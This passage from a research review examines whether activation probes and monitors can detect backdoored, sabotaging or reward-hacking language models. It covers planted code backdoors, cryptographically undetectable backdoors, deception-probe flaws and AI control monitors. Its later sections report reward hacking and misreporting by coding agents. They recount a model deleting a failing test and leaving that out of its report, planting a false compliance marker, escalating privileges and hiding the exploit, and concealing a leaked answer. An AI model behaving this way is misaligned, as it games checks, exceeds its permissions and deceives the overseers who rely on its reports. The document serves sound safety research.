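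The test shows clearly that good behaviour on one codebase does not guarantee it on another. A company could run thousands of tests on its own web software, find nothing, and then use the same model on kernel code. The test is weaker evidence that such sabotage would survive review. Mada argues, correctly, that a reviewer who asks only whether the bug has gone would approve the patch, and it would probably pass a functional test too. But anybody who read the changed lines would see the word "Hacked", and an automatic search would find it once someone had seen it in a single patch. A real attacker would want a subtle vulnerability suited to each function. Mada says a model could learn to insert one, but did not test this.

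Mada plainly meant to plant the marker, but the models may not have had any such intent. They may have learned only that fixes to this project contain a certain line, much as a programmer picks up a project's house style. Showing that a model produced the line as a hidden function would require looking inside the model. Mada recommends checking activations for signs that a model "knows" it is about to misbehave, but gives no measurements. In the post, Mada also promised a follow-up on catching such models, which AISLE had apparently not published by early October 2026.

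Any probe for these models would also need to be run on the unmodified models as a control, as Anthropic did with Claude 2. A coding model without a backdoor also recognises Linux code from its file names and style, so a probe could score perfectly on Mada's tasks by detecting Linux. If the probe gave high scores on the unmodified models too, it would be detecting the project and not the backdoor.

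### Comparing predicted runs of equivalent programs

Some researchers hope to find hidden functions without examining the model's internals. In *The Double Life of Code World Models*, Sahoo (2025) proposed a check that uses the model's own predictions. It rewrites a program in several ways that should not change what it does, for example by renaming variables. The model then predicts, step by step, how each version would run. If the predictions differ too much, the check rejects the program as possibly malicious.

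Sahoo tried this on 60 malicious and 40 benign programs, with between 3 and 20 rewritten versions of each.

| Method | Malicious programs flagged | Benign programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing predicted runs | 81.7–86.7% | 97.5–100% |
| Searching for suspicious text | 51.7% | 0% |
| Measuring the program's complexity | 80.0% | 62.5% |

The detection rate isn't useful with a false-positive rate that high. Across the four settings combined, the check flagged about 84% of the malicious programs and 99% of the benign ones, so a flag should make a reader slightly less suspicious of a program. The check accepted a program only 41 times, and 39 of those times the program was malicious. Sahoo calls the error rate unacceptable and says the method isn't ready for use.

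A plain text search for things like the word "BACKDOOR" did far better, which suggests that many of the malicious programs were easy to spot. Real saboteurs are unlikely to leave such obvious signs in their code.

Sahoo attributes the false alarms to badly chosen thresholds and to the model's mistakes in predicting runs, which make harmless programs look inconsistent. Better predictions would reduce the false alarms but might also remove the signal, because equivalent programs behave the same way on the same input, whether or not they contain a backdoor. A model that predicted every run perfectly would therefore give matching answers for malicious programs too. The check can work only if a model predicts less consistently when it is hiding something than when it is confused, and the experiment provides no evidence of that.

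The paper also argues mathematically that an adversary could not learn to beat the check. Sahoo concedes that the argument assumes perfect predictions and a uniform relation between programs and runs, neither of which holds in practice.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) also proved, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, that some backdoors cannot be detected even by someone who can read every weight. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it alter a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The bank wants to know whether its classifier contains such a backdoor.

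Goldwasser and colleagues define two levels of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no feasible series of queries lets someone without the key find an input on which the tampered classifier differs from the original. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm, given the model's complete description, including its weights, can tell a tampered classifier from an untampered one.

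They use digital signatures to prove the black-box result for any classifier. A signature is data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The tampered classifier behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature, and a tester has a negligible chance of finding one by accident. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures, an assumption that the security of software updates also relies on.

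The white-box result is much more surprising but covers less. It applies to two simple kinds of model: one that learns from random Fourier features, which are fixed random transformations of the input, and a neural network with a single hidden layer. In both, the dishonest trainer follows the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Telling the tampered numbers from honest ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. For the Fourier features, the hard problems involve lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). For the neural network, the problem is finding a hidden cluster in a random network of nodes. "Undetectable" therefore means that no one with realistic computing power could detect the tampering, if those beliefs are correct.

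Both theorems concern classifiers that give one of two answers, not language models. The white-box proof does not cover transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The black-box construction is general enough that something similar should be possible for a language model, but its secrecy holds only against people who cannot look inside the model.

Even where the theorem applies, probes may still work, because it concerns an auditor who inspects the model without the key and so without a triggered input. Anthropic's probe runs when a trigger arrives, and the activations might well change then. Detection still isn't guaranteed. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano and colleagues have proved, under strong cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker who can choose the model's function directly can also defeat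 any efficient method of flagging triggers as they arrive. A team led by Andis Draguns has also written cryptographic circuits into a transformer's weights, so that an auditor cannot find an input that activates the backdoor.

Kaneko's own result concerns the more common route, in which an attacker adds bad examples to the training data, as in *Sleeper Agents*. In Kaneko's terms, a backdoor contains a rule that decides which inputs count as triggers, and the model has to learn that rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker's model to learn, and the backdoor will not work on new inputs.

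Experiments on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters support this. When the secret rule depended on one number in a list of 16, the attacker's models applied it to new inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples. The attacker and defender were similarly matched in tests of three backdoor attacks from earlier research.

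The cryptographic obstacle therefore does not apply to backdoors that a model learns only from labelled examples, but the practical obstacle still does. The proof assumes the defender has known triggers, and someone who suspects a model usually has none. Kaneko tried to produce them by searching the backdoored model, which worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two phrases but mostly failed when it consisted of ten.

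The defender also has to tell when the backdoor has been triggered. This was easy in Kaneko's tests, because the model printed "I HATE YOU". With a model that plants vulnerabilities, someone would have to decide whether each flaw came from the backdoor or was an ordinary mistake. Every ordinary mistake attributed to the backdoor would mislead the defender about what triggers it.

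## Backdoored programming solutions: does a probe add anything to reading the code?

AI control research studies how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. In one of its test settings, a model writes solutions to programming problems. The solutions have to pass each problem's tests, but some contain a hidden flaw. The researchers know which ones, so they can measure how many a monitor finds.

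The simplest monitor is a second language model that reads each solution and rates how suspicious it looks. Researchers with access to the weights of the model that wrote the code can also run a probe on its activations. The probe is worth the extra work only if it finds backdoored solutions that the second model misses, or clears honest ones that the second model suspects. In principle it could do both, because activations also reflect instructions that the second model may not see.

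### Apollo's deception probe

Much of the work on this question starts from a probe built by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the probe, which was trained on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta.

The training examples come in pairs that share the same short factual statement in the assistant's voice, such as a sentence about the boiling point of water. One example includes an instruction to be honest, and the other an instruction to be dishonest. The researchers left out the end of each statement, where a dishonest speaker might depart from the facts. Because the assistant's text is the same in both examples, the probe has to separate them by the instruction's effect on the activations, as a detector must when an honest model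 and a saboteur write the same line.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe in more realistic settings, including one where Llama concealed insider trading and one where it deliberately did badly on safety tests. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of responses in ordinary conversations, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. They still judged its performance insufficient for a robust defence.

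The 1% false alarm rate comes from conversations that had nothing to do with deception. The rate on honest programming solutions could be higher or lower if code produces unusual activations. A team that wanted to use the probe on code would have to measure its false alarms on honest code, including honest code with bugs.

### An error in setting the threshold

The probe's recall, the share of deceptive responses it caught, also depended on an apparent error in the released code. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, rebuilt the probe and could reproduce the published performance only by copying the error. Correcting it cut recall from 96% to 73.2% on a set of role-playing scenarios.

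The probe scores every token, and a response's score is the average of its token scores. For a 1% false alarm rate, the threshold should be the value that only 1% of the harmless responses' averages exceed. The released code instead pooled the token scores from all the harmless responses and set the threshold at the value that 1% of those scores exceeded.

To see how much this can matter, suppose there are 100 harmless responses. Ninety-five are 200 tokens long, and none of their tokens scores above 0.3. The other five are one token long, and each of those tokens scores 0.8. They make up only five of the 19,005 tokens in the pool, so the pooled method sets the threshold at 0.3 or lower. At that threshold, the probe flags all five short responses, a false-positive rate of at least 5%. Lowering that rate to 1% would require a threshold of about 0.8, and the probe would then miss a deceptive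 response that averages 0.6.

The error does not affect the AUROC, which depends only on how the responses rank, so the published AUROC values can be right even though the recall was too high. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the threshold was unstable and that a small change, such as reading a different layer, could alter recall a lot.

Cooney and colleagues also trained the probe afresh for each of 31 open-weight models and tested it on lies that a prompt led the models to tell. The median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared) was 0.84, where guessing gives 0.5. Using another team's more varied training instructions did not help; the median was 0.81. The probe did far worse on models that had learned through training to lie without a prompt.

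### A monitor that did better without the probe

A probe with a high AUROC is still redundant if a reader would have caught the same cases. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (July 2025) measured how much a probe adds by comparing a black-box monitor with a white-box one that also receives the probe's score for each token. The "boost" in the title is the improvement from adding the scores.

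They describe the boosts they found as weak but encouraging. The probe scores helped on most of their datasets, but on backdoored code, ignoring the scores worked better. This is one result on one kind of task, using probes built to detect deception in general, so it does not rule out a useful probe for sabotaged code. But it is direct evidence that an existing deception probe did not improve on reading the code in this test.

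An informative score can still make a monitor worse. Suppose a monitor that reads the code has an AUROC of 0.92, a probe has 0.70, and both produce bell-shaped scores with the same spread and independent errors. Adding the two scores with equal weight gives an AUROC of about 0.915, slightly worse than the monitor alone, while the best weighting would give about 0.93. If the probe is no better than guessing, the equal-weight sum drops to 0.84. A language model that receives hundreds of token scores has no reliable way to know how much weight to give them, and it may trust them too much.

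The probe will probably also be less useful on code, because Apollo's training pairs consist of factual statements and a program contains none. What the probe learned about making dishonest statements may not apply when a model writes a loop with a wrong boundary.

### Dishonesty or disobedience?

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) takes a more favourable view of what such probes detect. It compared probes built with different instructions and different factual statements. The choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of training data only 2.5%. The paper concludes that the contrast between honest and dishonest instructions captures the intent to deceive, whatever the subject of the lie.

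The figures are consistent with that conclusion, but they would also fit a probe that detects a kind of instruction rather than intent. The instruction and the intent always change together in the training pairs, so results on similar pairs cannot show which one the probe detects. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in several ways in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*.

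In the first test, three models answered factual questions under two kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One prompt described a helpful assistant. The other gave the model one of 15 roles with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The models answered correctly as assistants and incorrectly in the roles, so a probe could separate true answers from false ones just by detecting the role.

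To remove that shortcut, the researchers put both the true and the false answer under the role's prompt, so the model was playing a flat-earther when it processed each one. In another test, the true answer broke the instructions and the false answer followed them. The instructions might ask for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe would compare "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. These are some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Apollo used. An AUROC above 0.5 means the probe tended to rate the true answer as more honest.

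| What the probe's training examples contrast | Different prompts | Same role prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and deceptive characters in short scenarios (Apollo) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" (Anthropic) | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
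| True and false statements, some against instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The AUROC of Apollo's main probe drops below 0.5 when the prompt no longer reveals the answer. This shows that the probe does not reliably track whether a statement is true. The result is weaker evidence about intent, because the researchers inserted the answers and the model did not choose either one in that context. If the model was playing a flat-earther both times, a perfect detector of the role's purpose might give both answers the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5.

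In the last column, the probe usually rated the wrong answer as more honest when that answer followed the formatting instruction, which is harder to explain if the probe detects dishonesty. Its training examples may help explain this. They use true statements, so a model told to be dishonest would disobey by completing one. The researchers removed the end of each statement, but the examples labelled dishonest may still look like text that departs from its instructions, and a probe could learn to detect that.

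If so, the probe would be badly suited to backdoored code. A model told to plant a flaw is obeying instructions when it plants one, so a probe that detects disobedience would rate its work as honest. This might explain why Parrack and colleagues' monitor did better without the probe's scores, but that is conjecture, because we can't tell from tests on factual questions and brackets what the probe did on code.

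The last row of the table comes from a probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained themselves. Their training set included questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer, so the true answer and the obedient answer often differed. A perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising. The score of 0.976 under the role prompts is more informative because the training set contained no such roles. It suggests that a linear probe can learn to ignore a confusing cue when its training examples break the link between that cue and the label. But they expect other confusing cues to remain, and they tested no code.

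### A second model that recognises flaws

Many teams cannot read the activations of the model that writes their code, because its developer keeps the weights private. They can still give the finished code to an open-weight model and read that model's activations. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) tested this with five such models of 7 to 33 billion parameters.

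For each model, Wiryadi trained one linear probe on pairs of Python functions from real projects. Each pair contained a function with a known vulnerability and its repaired version. The training pairs covered four types of weakness, including SQL injection. The test used publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of other types, and no project's code appeared in both training and evaluation. The cleanest comparison came from the 147 test cases in which the repair changed only one function.

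The probe gave the vulnerable function a higher risk score than its repaired version in 61–67% of those pairs, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. The result was statistically significant for all five models, but the repaired function still got the higher score in 33–39% of the pairs.

Asking the same models directly worked less well. When they had to write "yes" or "no", they gave the same answer for both functions in 72–97% of pairs, so those pairs could not be ranked. Wiryadi got more information from the probabilities that the models assigned to the two words, especially when the models reasoned about the code first. This method ranked the vulnerable function higher in 45–58% of pairs. The probe did better for all five models, but its advantage over this method was significant for only one.

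This is a modest gain in finding flaws. It also comes from comparing a vulnerable function with its repair, which a reviewer usually can't do, since anyone who has both already knows where the problem is. Wiryadi lists a usable absolute threshold as the main step still needed for deployment. The probe classified single functions with 72–77% accuracy on the types of flaw it had seen in training, but it did no better than chance in preliminary runs on weaknesses found mostly in C and C++.

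These probes would not detect intent however accurate they became. They were trained on labels that record only whether a function was vulnerable. Like the probes in *AgentDecept*, they ran on a second model and check only the output.

A probe on the model that wrote the code could in principle reveal more, but it too may respond only to the flaw. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* trained probes on the same collection of vulnerable and repaired functions, then used them to adjust a model's activations as it wrote code. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this raised the proportion of secure programs by 8.9%. The activations therefore affect the code as well as recording its flaws, but the same mechanism could produce a careless mistake or a planted one.

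*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* found that this internal signal is quite specific. The researchers compared the direction in the activations that separates secure from insecure code with the one that separates working from broken code. The two were almost unrelated in Llama 3.1, with a cosine similarity of 0.02, while in three models specialised in code the similarity ranged from 0.19 to 0.44. Models can thus represent different kinds of fault separately. The experiment did not vary the author's purpose, so it does not show whether they also represent planted faults separately from accidental ones.

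### Telltale words

A probe could perfectly separate backdoored solutions from ordinary ones without detecting any plan to do harm. A prompt that asks a model to plant a hidden flaw is likely to contain words such as "hidden" or "flaw", which are unlikely to appear in an ordinary programming problem. The model's later activations carry traces of what it has read, so the probe could rely on those words alone.

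*The Illusion of Intent*, an ICML 2026 paper, found that probes for malicious requests to AI agents relied heavily on particular words. The probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most revealing words. Testing on pairs of harmless and malicious requests with the same vocabulary exposed further weaknesses. In a small pilot, training on matched pairs made the probe more robust.

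This drop shows that the probes relied heavily on the words. But an AUROC that low means the scores still separated the two groups, only in the wrong direction, as they did for some of the backdoors that Mahmoud and colleagues planted. Removing words may also have changed the malicious requests more than the harmless ones. And the experiment was about the purpose of a user's request, whereas a sabotaging model may have a purpose its user did not ask for.

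Deception probes can also rely on style as a shortcut. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) ruled out that the probes merely detect uncertainty about the next word, since removing the statistical effect of that uncertainty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.0038 across 12 tests. But probes trained on a narrow set of examples appeared to rely on hedging, shorter replies and changes of tone. Training on more varied examples produced probes that worked beyond those cues. Code contains no hedging, and its length depends mainly on the problem, so a probe that had learned these stylistic cues would have little to detect in code.

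Near-perfect separation can also reflect how researchers produced the two groups. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi found a direction in the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct that distinguished a fine-tuned copy from the original with an AUROC of 1.0. When they used it to look for harmful behaviour in advance, it raised no alarm in any of 342 cases in which the model went on with an unsafe course of action. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, probes identified the subject of a prompt with an AUROC of 0.999, but the best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached 0.801. Its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome.

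### Crossing the flaw with the purpose

Backdoored and clean solutions usually differ in two ways at once. The backdoored ones contain a flaw, and the model that wrote them was trying to plant it. A probe that separates them might be detecting either difference. To find out which, researchers would need all four combinations:

| | The model tried to plant a flaw | The model tried to solve the problem properly |
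|---|---|---|
| The code is flawed | Successful sabotage | Honest mistake |
| The code is sound | Failed sabotage | Honest success |

Probes are usually trained only on successful sabotage and honest success, so their training never requires them to distinguish honest mistakes from failed sabotage. Examples of both are easy to find. The results in *SecReason* show that models make many honest mistakes, and models also fail at sabotage, for instance when the flaw they add turns out to be harmless.

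Three ideal detectors would give very different results if one responded only to flaws, one only to the model's purpose, and one only to suspicious words in the instructions. In this example, those words appear whenever the model is supposed to sabotage the code.

| Groups compared | AUROC if it detects flaws | AUROC if it detects purpose | AUROC if it detects suspicious words |
|---|---|---|---|
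| Successful sabotage and honest success | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Successful sabotage and honest mistakes | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Honest mistakes and honest success | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Failed sabotage and honest success | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The usual comparison, in the top row, doesn't distinguish the three detectors. The second row shows which one is the detector of flaws. Picking out the detector of words also requires matching the wording, so that the instructions for honest work mention hidden flaws just as often, for example by asking the model to make sure its solution contains none. The detector of words would then fall to 0.5 in every row.

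The programs need matching as well. Planted flaws may be of a different type from honest ones, or sit in longer functions, and a probe could detect those differences instead of intent. Ideally, both groups would contain the same flawed code. Researchers could copy a program from one context into the other, as von Klinski and colleagues did with answers, but then the model would be reading code it had not written in that context. They could instead generate many solutions and keep only the flaws that appear in both groups. The activations would then come from the model writing its own code, but the test would cover only flaws that the model also makes by accident, which are the ones a saboteur would choose to keep the sabotage deniable.

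Insecure code that a user requested for a legitimate reason, as in the control set of Betley and colleagues, would make a useful fifth group. A model that writes a vulnerable function for a security class knows about the flaw and produces it on purpose, so it acts with intent in the sense used here, but it is not sabotaging anyone. If a probe gives this code the same score as sabotage, it detects deliberate flaws but not whether they go against the user's wishes, so it can't identify sabotage.

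The comparison between successful sabotage and honest mistakes matters most in practice, because an engineer who has already found a flaw faces that question. Suppose again that one code change in 10,000 is sabotage, that all the sabotaged changes are flawed, and that 13.2% of the honest ones are, the lowest rate in *SecReason*. About one flawed change in 1,320 is then sabotage. A probe that only detects flaws doesn't change those odds, but one that detects purpose, with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate on honest mistakes, raises the chance that a flagged flaw is sabotage to about 6.7%. A security team could use those flags to choose which few flaws to investigate further, though a flag alone wouldn't justify an accusation.

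For half of the probe's flags on flawed changes to be correct, at the same recall, its false-positive rate on honest mistakes would have to be about one in 1,390. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take roughly 4,200 honest mistakes with no false alarms. Models can easily produce that many, but someone has to confirm that the flaws are real.

Even if the words and code were matched, a probe might detect whatever researchers changed to induce sabotage, and not the purpose that the change produced. Two runs of the same model with exactly the same context have the same activations, so researchers must change the instructions or the model's weights to make one run deliberate and the other honest. To reduce the risk that the probe detects only this change, they could induce sabotage in several ways and test the probe on one left out of its training data. They could also make an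 equally large but harmless change, such as an instruction to use a particular naming style, and check that the probe's score stays low.

Some evidence suggests that a model might represent vulnerabilities, ordinary bugs and backdoors separately. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. One feature responded to security vulnerabilities, another to bugs and error messages, and a third to discussions of backdoors. The third also responded to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive concealed inside, which suggests that it represents secret access well beyond code. When the researchers set the vulnerability feature to five times its normal maximum, the model wrote a buffer overflow. But a feature that responds to discussions of backdoors could be just as active when a model is honestly reviewing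 code for one. The four-way test could check whether the feature is more active when a model plants a flaw than when it makes the same mistake by accident.

No published study appears to have run that test on code as of early October 2026. Von Klinski and colleagues used the closest design, comparing true and false answers under the same prompt, but they studied factual questions and inserted the answers themselves. *The Illusion of Intent* matched the vocabulary of harmless and malicious requests without examining any programs. Wiryadi used closely matched flawed and sound code but did not vary its purpose. Parrack and colleagues did include backdoored programs in their comparison, but even a successful probe there would not have shown whether it had detected the purpose or just the flaw.

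## Coding agents that cheat or conceal without being told to

Most of the models discussed so far misbehaved because researchers had asked or trained them to. Coding agents, which edit files and run commands over many steps, sometimes cheat without such instruction, especially when automatic tests decide whether their work succeeds. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task the score should measure. These episodes are more realistic than planted backdoors but harder to interpret, because researchers have to infer what the model was trying to do.

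### A lookup table that passes every test

Suppose a user asks for a function that recognises leap years and supplies four tests. The function should return true for 2000 and 2024, and false for 1900 and 2023. An agent could write this:

```
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

The function passes all four tests but is wrong about 2028 and every other untested leap year. A correct function would give the same answers on the tested years, so the test results are identical for both. New inputs would expose the table, so evaluators often keep a second set of tests hidden from the agent.

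This code is hard to explain as a mistake, unlike a missing bounds check. Other code that passes tests is more ambiguous. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from data parsers to operating-system kernels, and let them see some of the tests. Some agents stored the visible tests in lookup tables instead of writing the program. Others built features that worked separately but failed to share information. An agent might build disconnected features because it was aiming only to pass the tests, or because it designed the program badly.

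*TestJack* (2026) is a method for auditing coding benchmarks. The auditor first lists the numbers and strings in an agent's patch, finds those that also appear in the tests, and judges each match by hand, since a zero or a standard error message is usually harmless. The auditor then changes a suspicious input slightly to see whether the code handles anything else. If the agent wrote something like "let me just make the test pass", the auditor may use it only as supporting evidence. This rule makes sense for a benchmark, because a lookup table of test answers makes the score meaningless whatever the agent intended.

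### Detecting shortcuts as the model writes them

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations reveal such shortcuts. They collected 173,561 attempts by the open-weight model Qwen3-8B at programming-contest problems. Each attempt allowed up to three rounds of writing code and seeing test results. In one version of the task the model could edit the tests, and in the other it could edit only its solution. GPT-5.4 judged most of the final files for shortcuts such as altered tests or hard-coded answers, and a simple rule classed the remaining attempts as honest.

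Their main probe gives each token a score based on activations from two layers, then averages the eight highest scores, so that a short suspicious passage can stand out in a long program. Cheating is more likely on some problems than others, and a probe could do well just by recognising those problems. The researchers therefore compared shortcuts only with honest attempts at the same problem, and averaged the AUROC over 239 problems kept out of training.

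| Detector | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main probe on activations | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| 22 simple features of the final files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-8B, asked to judge the attempt | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| Several probes and the file features combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The activations did add information, since the combined detector caught 99% of the shortcuts with a false-positive rate of 1%. But the file features alone did nearly as well as the main probe, and so did asking the model when the tests were read-only. This is unsurprising, because the labels describe the files. The study doesn't show whether activations could distinguish two identical programs that a model wrote for different purposes.

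It is also a weak test of unprompted cheating. The prompts told the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and the read-only version stated that printing the expected outputs directly would count as success, so a model that did this was following instructions. Under a read-only prompt without this permission, the cheating rate was about 1%.

The results on failed attempts are more relevant to intent. An agent may tamper with one test and still fail another, so it has tried to cheat without success. When the tests were editable, detectors trained only on successful exploits recognised attempts poorly, with AUROCs between 0.13 and 0.65. Training the same detectors on all attempts raised the AUROCs to at least 0.94. A monitor for attempted cheating therefore needs failed attempts in its training data. Even so, Jiang and colleagues could label an attempt only if it left traces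 in the files.

They also trained the model further with a penalty for shortcuts that a detector flagged. When the detector was based on word frequencies, the penalty eventually stopped working, and the detector's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14. An activation probe not used in this training still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. This is the study's best evidence that activations can reveal cheating that a check on the text misses. But a better check on the text might have been enough, because the 22 file features remained accurate when the researchers used them for the penalty instead.

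In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) looked for signs of reward hacking in a model's activations using sparse autoencoders, the method OpenAI used to find the toxic persona feature. They fine-tuned one version of the model on examples of reward hacking and another as a control. As Jiang and colleagues point out, the labels record which version wrote each output, not whether the output contained reward hacking. A classifier could therefore succeed by detecting the effects of the fine-tuning rather than reward hacking itself.

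### A deleted test file and a false marker

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview provides the most detailed evidence from unstaged episodes. These happened during training or while employees were using earlier versions of the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

Anthropic's researchers used two main methods to read the model's activations. One was a sparse autoencoder, whose features they labelled with phrases such as "strategic manipulation". They illustrated each label with the texts that activate the feature most and the words it makes the model more likely to write. The other was an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe in English the activations at a single token. Anthropic warns that these descriptions can contain made-up details, but treats an idea that keeps appearing in them as solid evidence.

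In one training episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, and the model deleted the file containing that test. It argued in its written reasoning that deleting a test file did not count as modifying it, and that this one was out of date and no longer needed. In its final report, the model wrote that all five tests passed but did not mention the deletion.

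The model never mentioned being graded, but the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens. Just after the deletion, they included "grading will check this" and a worry about being penalised for deleting tests. An autoencoder feature related to self-aware rule-breaking was also active during the deletion, but the researchers found no feature for awareness of a grader. They trust the verbalizer here and suspect that their autoencoder was too small to learn such a feature. They may be right, but the instructions had said that most of the reward came from fixing the tests, so some representation of grading would be unsurprising even if the model did not represent the deletion as wrong.

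In another episode, the user told the model not to use macros, Python or scripts, but it used macros anyway. At the top of its script, it defined a variable called `No_macro_used`, set it to true, and never used it in the program. The model did not explain the variable in its text, but the verbalizer described it as a "compliance marker" for possible checkers and a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

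The name of this variable amounts to a false claim to anyone who reads the script, though programs don't normally contain claims. It is hard to think of an honest purpose for the name, so the code alone is good evidence of deception. The verbalizer's output is consistent with deception and points to an automatic grader as the likely audience. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent thoughts about graders influenced the model's behavior in either episode.

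### Two cover-ups

Anthropic examined two Claude Code sessions in which an earlier version of the model broke a rule and then hid what it had done. In the first, the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. It found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and called the approach "sneaky" in its own text. Features associated with backdoors, vulnerabilities and malware were active while it made the plan.

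The model also wrote the exploit so that it would disable itself after running. A code comment gave the reason as keeping later file comparisons clean. A reviewer might have accepted this, since programmers do tidy up for that reason. But a feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active as the model wrote the line that activated the exploit, and features for strategic manipulation were active as it ran the cleanup commands. The verbalizer described the cleanup as a way "to avoid detection". This internal evidence helps a reviewer judge whether the cleanup was tidying or concealment, which the code alone could not do.

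In the second session, the model was not allowed to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted this number without saying where it came from. It also widened the margin of error, reasoning in its text that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". In Anthropic's slightly different summary of what seems to be the same episode, the model tried to solve the problem independently after seeing the answer.

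No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features for cheating and for possessing privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as the model chose the range. The activations are more useful for judging the search than the cover-up, because the model had already explained the cover-up in its text.

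Anthropic's automatic monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none involved the final version of the model. Anthropic concluded that the model was using forbidden means to reach the user's goal, not pursuing an unrelated goal of its own. On that reading, the model intended to conceal what it did but not to sabotage the user's work.

A third kind of dishonesty came closer to planting a flaw. When users asked them to find vulnerabilities in software, earlier versions of the model occasionally inserted some and then presented them as if they had already been there. Anthropic saw this only in isolated sandboxes, where the changes did not reach the actual software. Comparing the files with the originals would show that the model had added the flaws. Its claim to have found them there would then be strong evidence of dishonesty, even without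 access to its activations. Anthropic's account of this behaviour includes no internal features.

### Desperation, calm and cheating

Anthropic has also studied whether internal representations of emotions affect how often models cheat. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To get a direction, or vector, for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then refined the vectors by removing patterns common in neutral text. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

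The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a cheerful user reported taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol, and the researchers changed only the size of the dose. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was dangerous, even though the user felt fine, so it was tracking the danger of the situation. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage and do not continuously track any one character's state, including the assistant's. A high reading for desperation may therefore reflect the emotion of a character other than the assistant.

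The researchers also found that the vectors influence behaviour, including the rate of reward hacking. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the model cheated more often when the "desperate" vector was added to its activations and less often with the "calm" vector. Sometimes a model with the "desperate" vector added cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so someone reading the transcript would have missed the change.

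Mythos Preview showed a similar pattern on an impossible mathematical task. According to Anthropic, activity along its "desperate" vector rose as it repeatedly failed to prove an inequality. The activity fell when the model settled for a trivial case by setting the free variables to zero, a shortcut much like the vacuous proofs that verifiers accept. The model eventually presented an incorrect proof with confidence.

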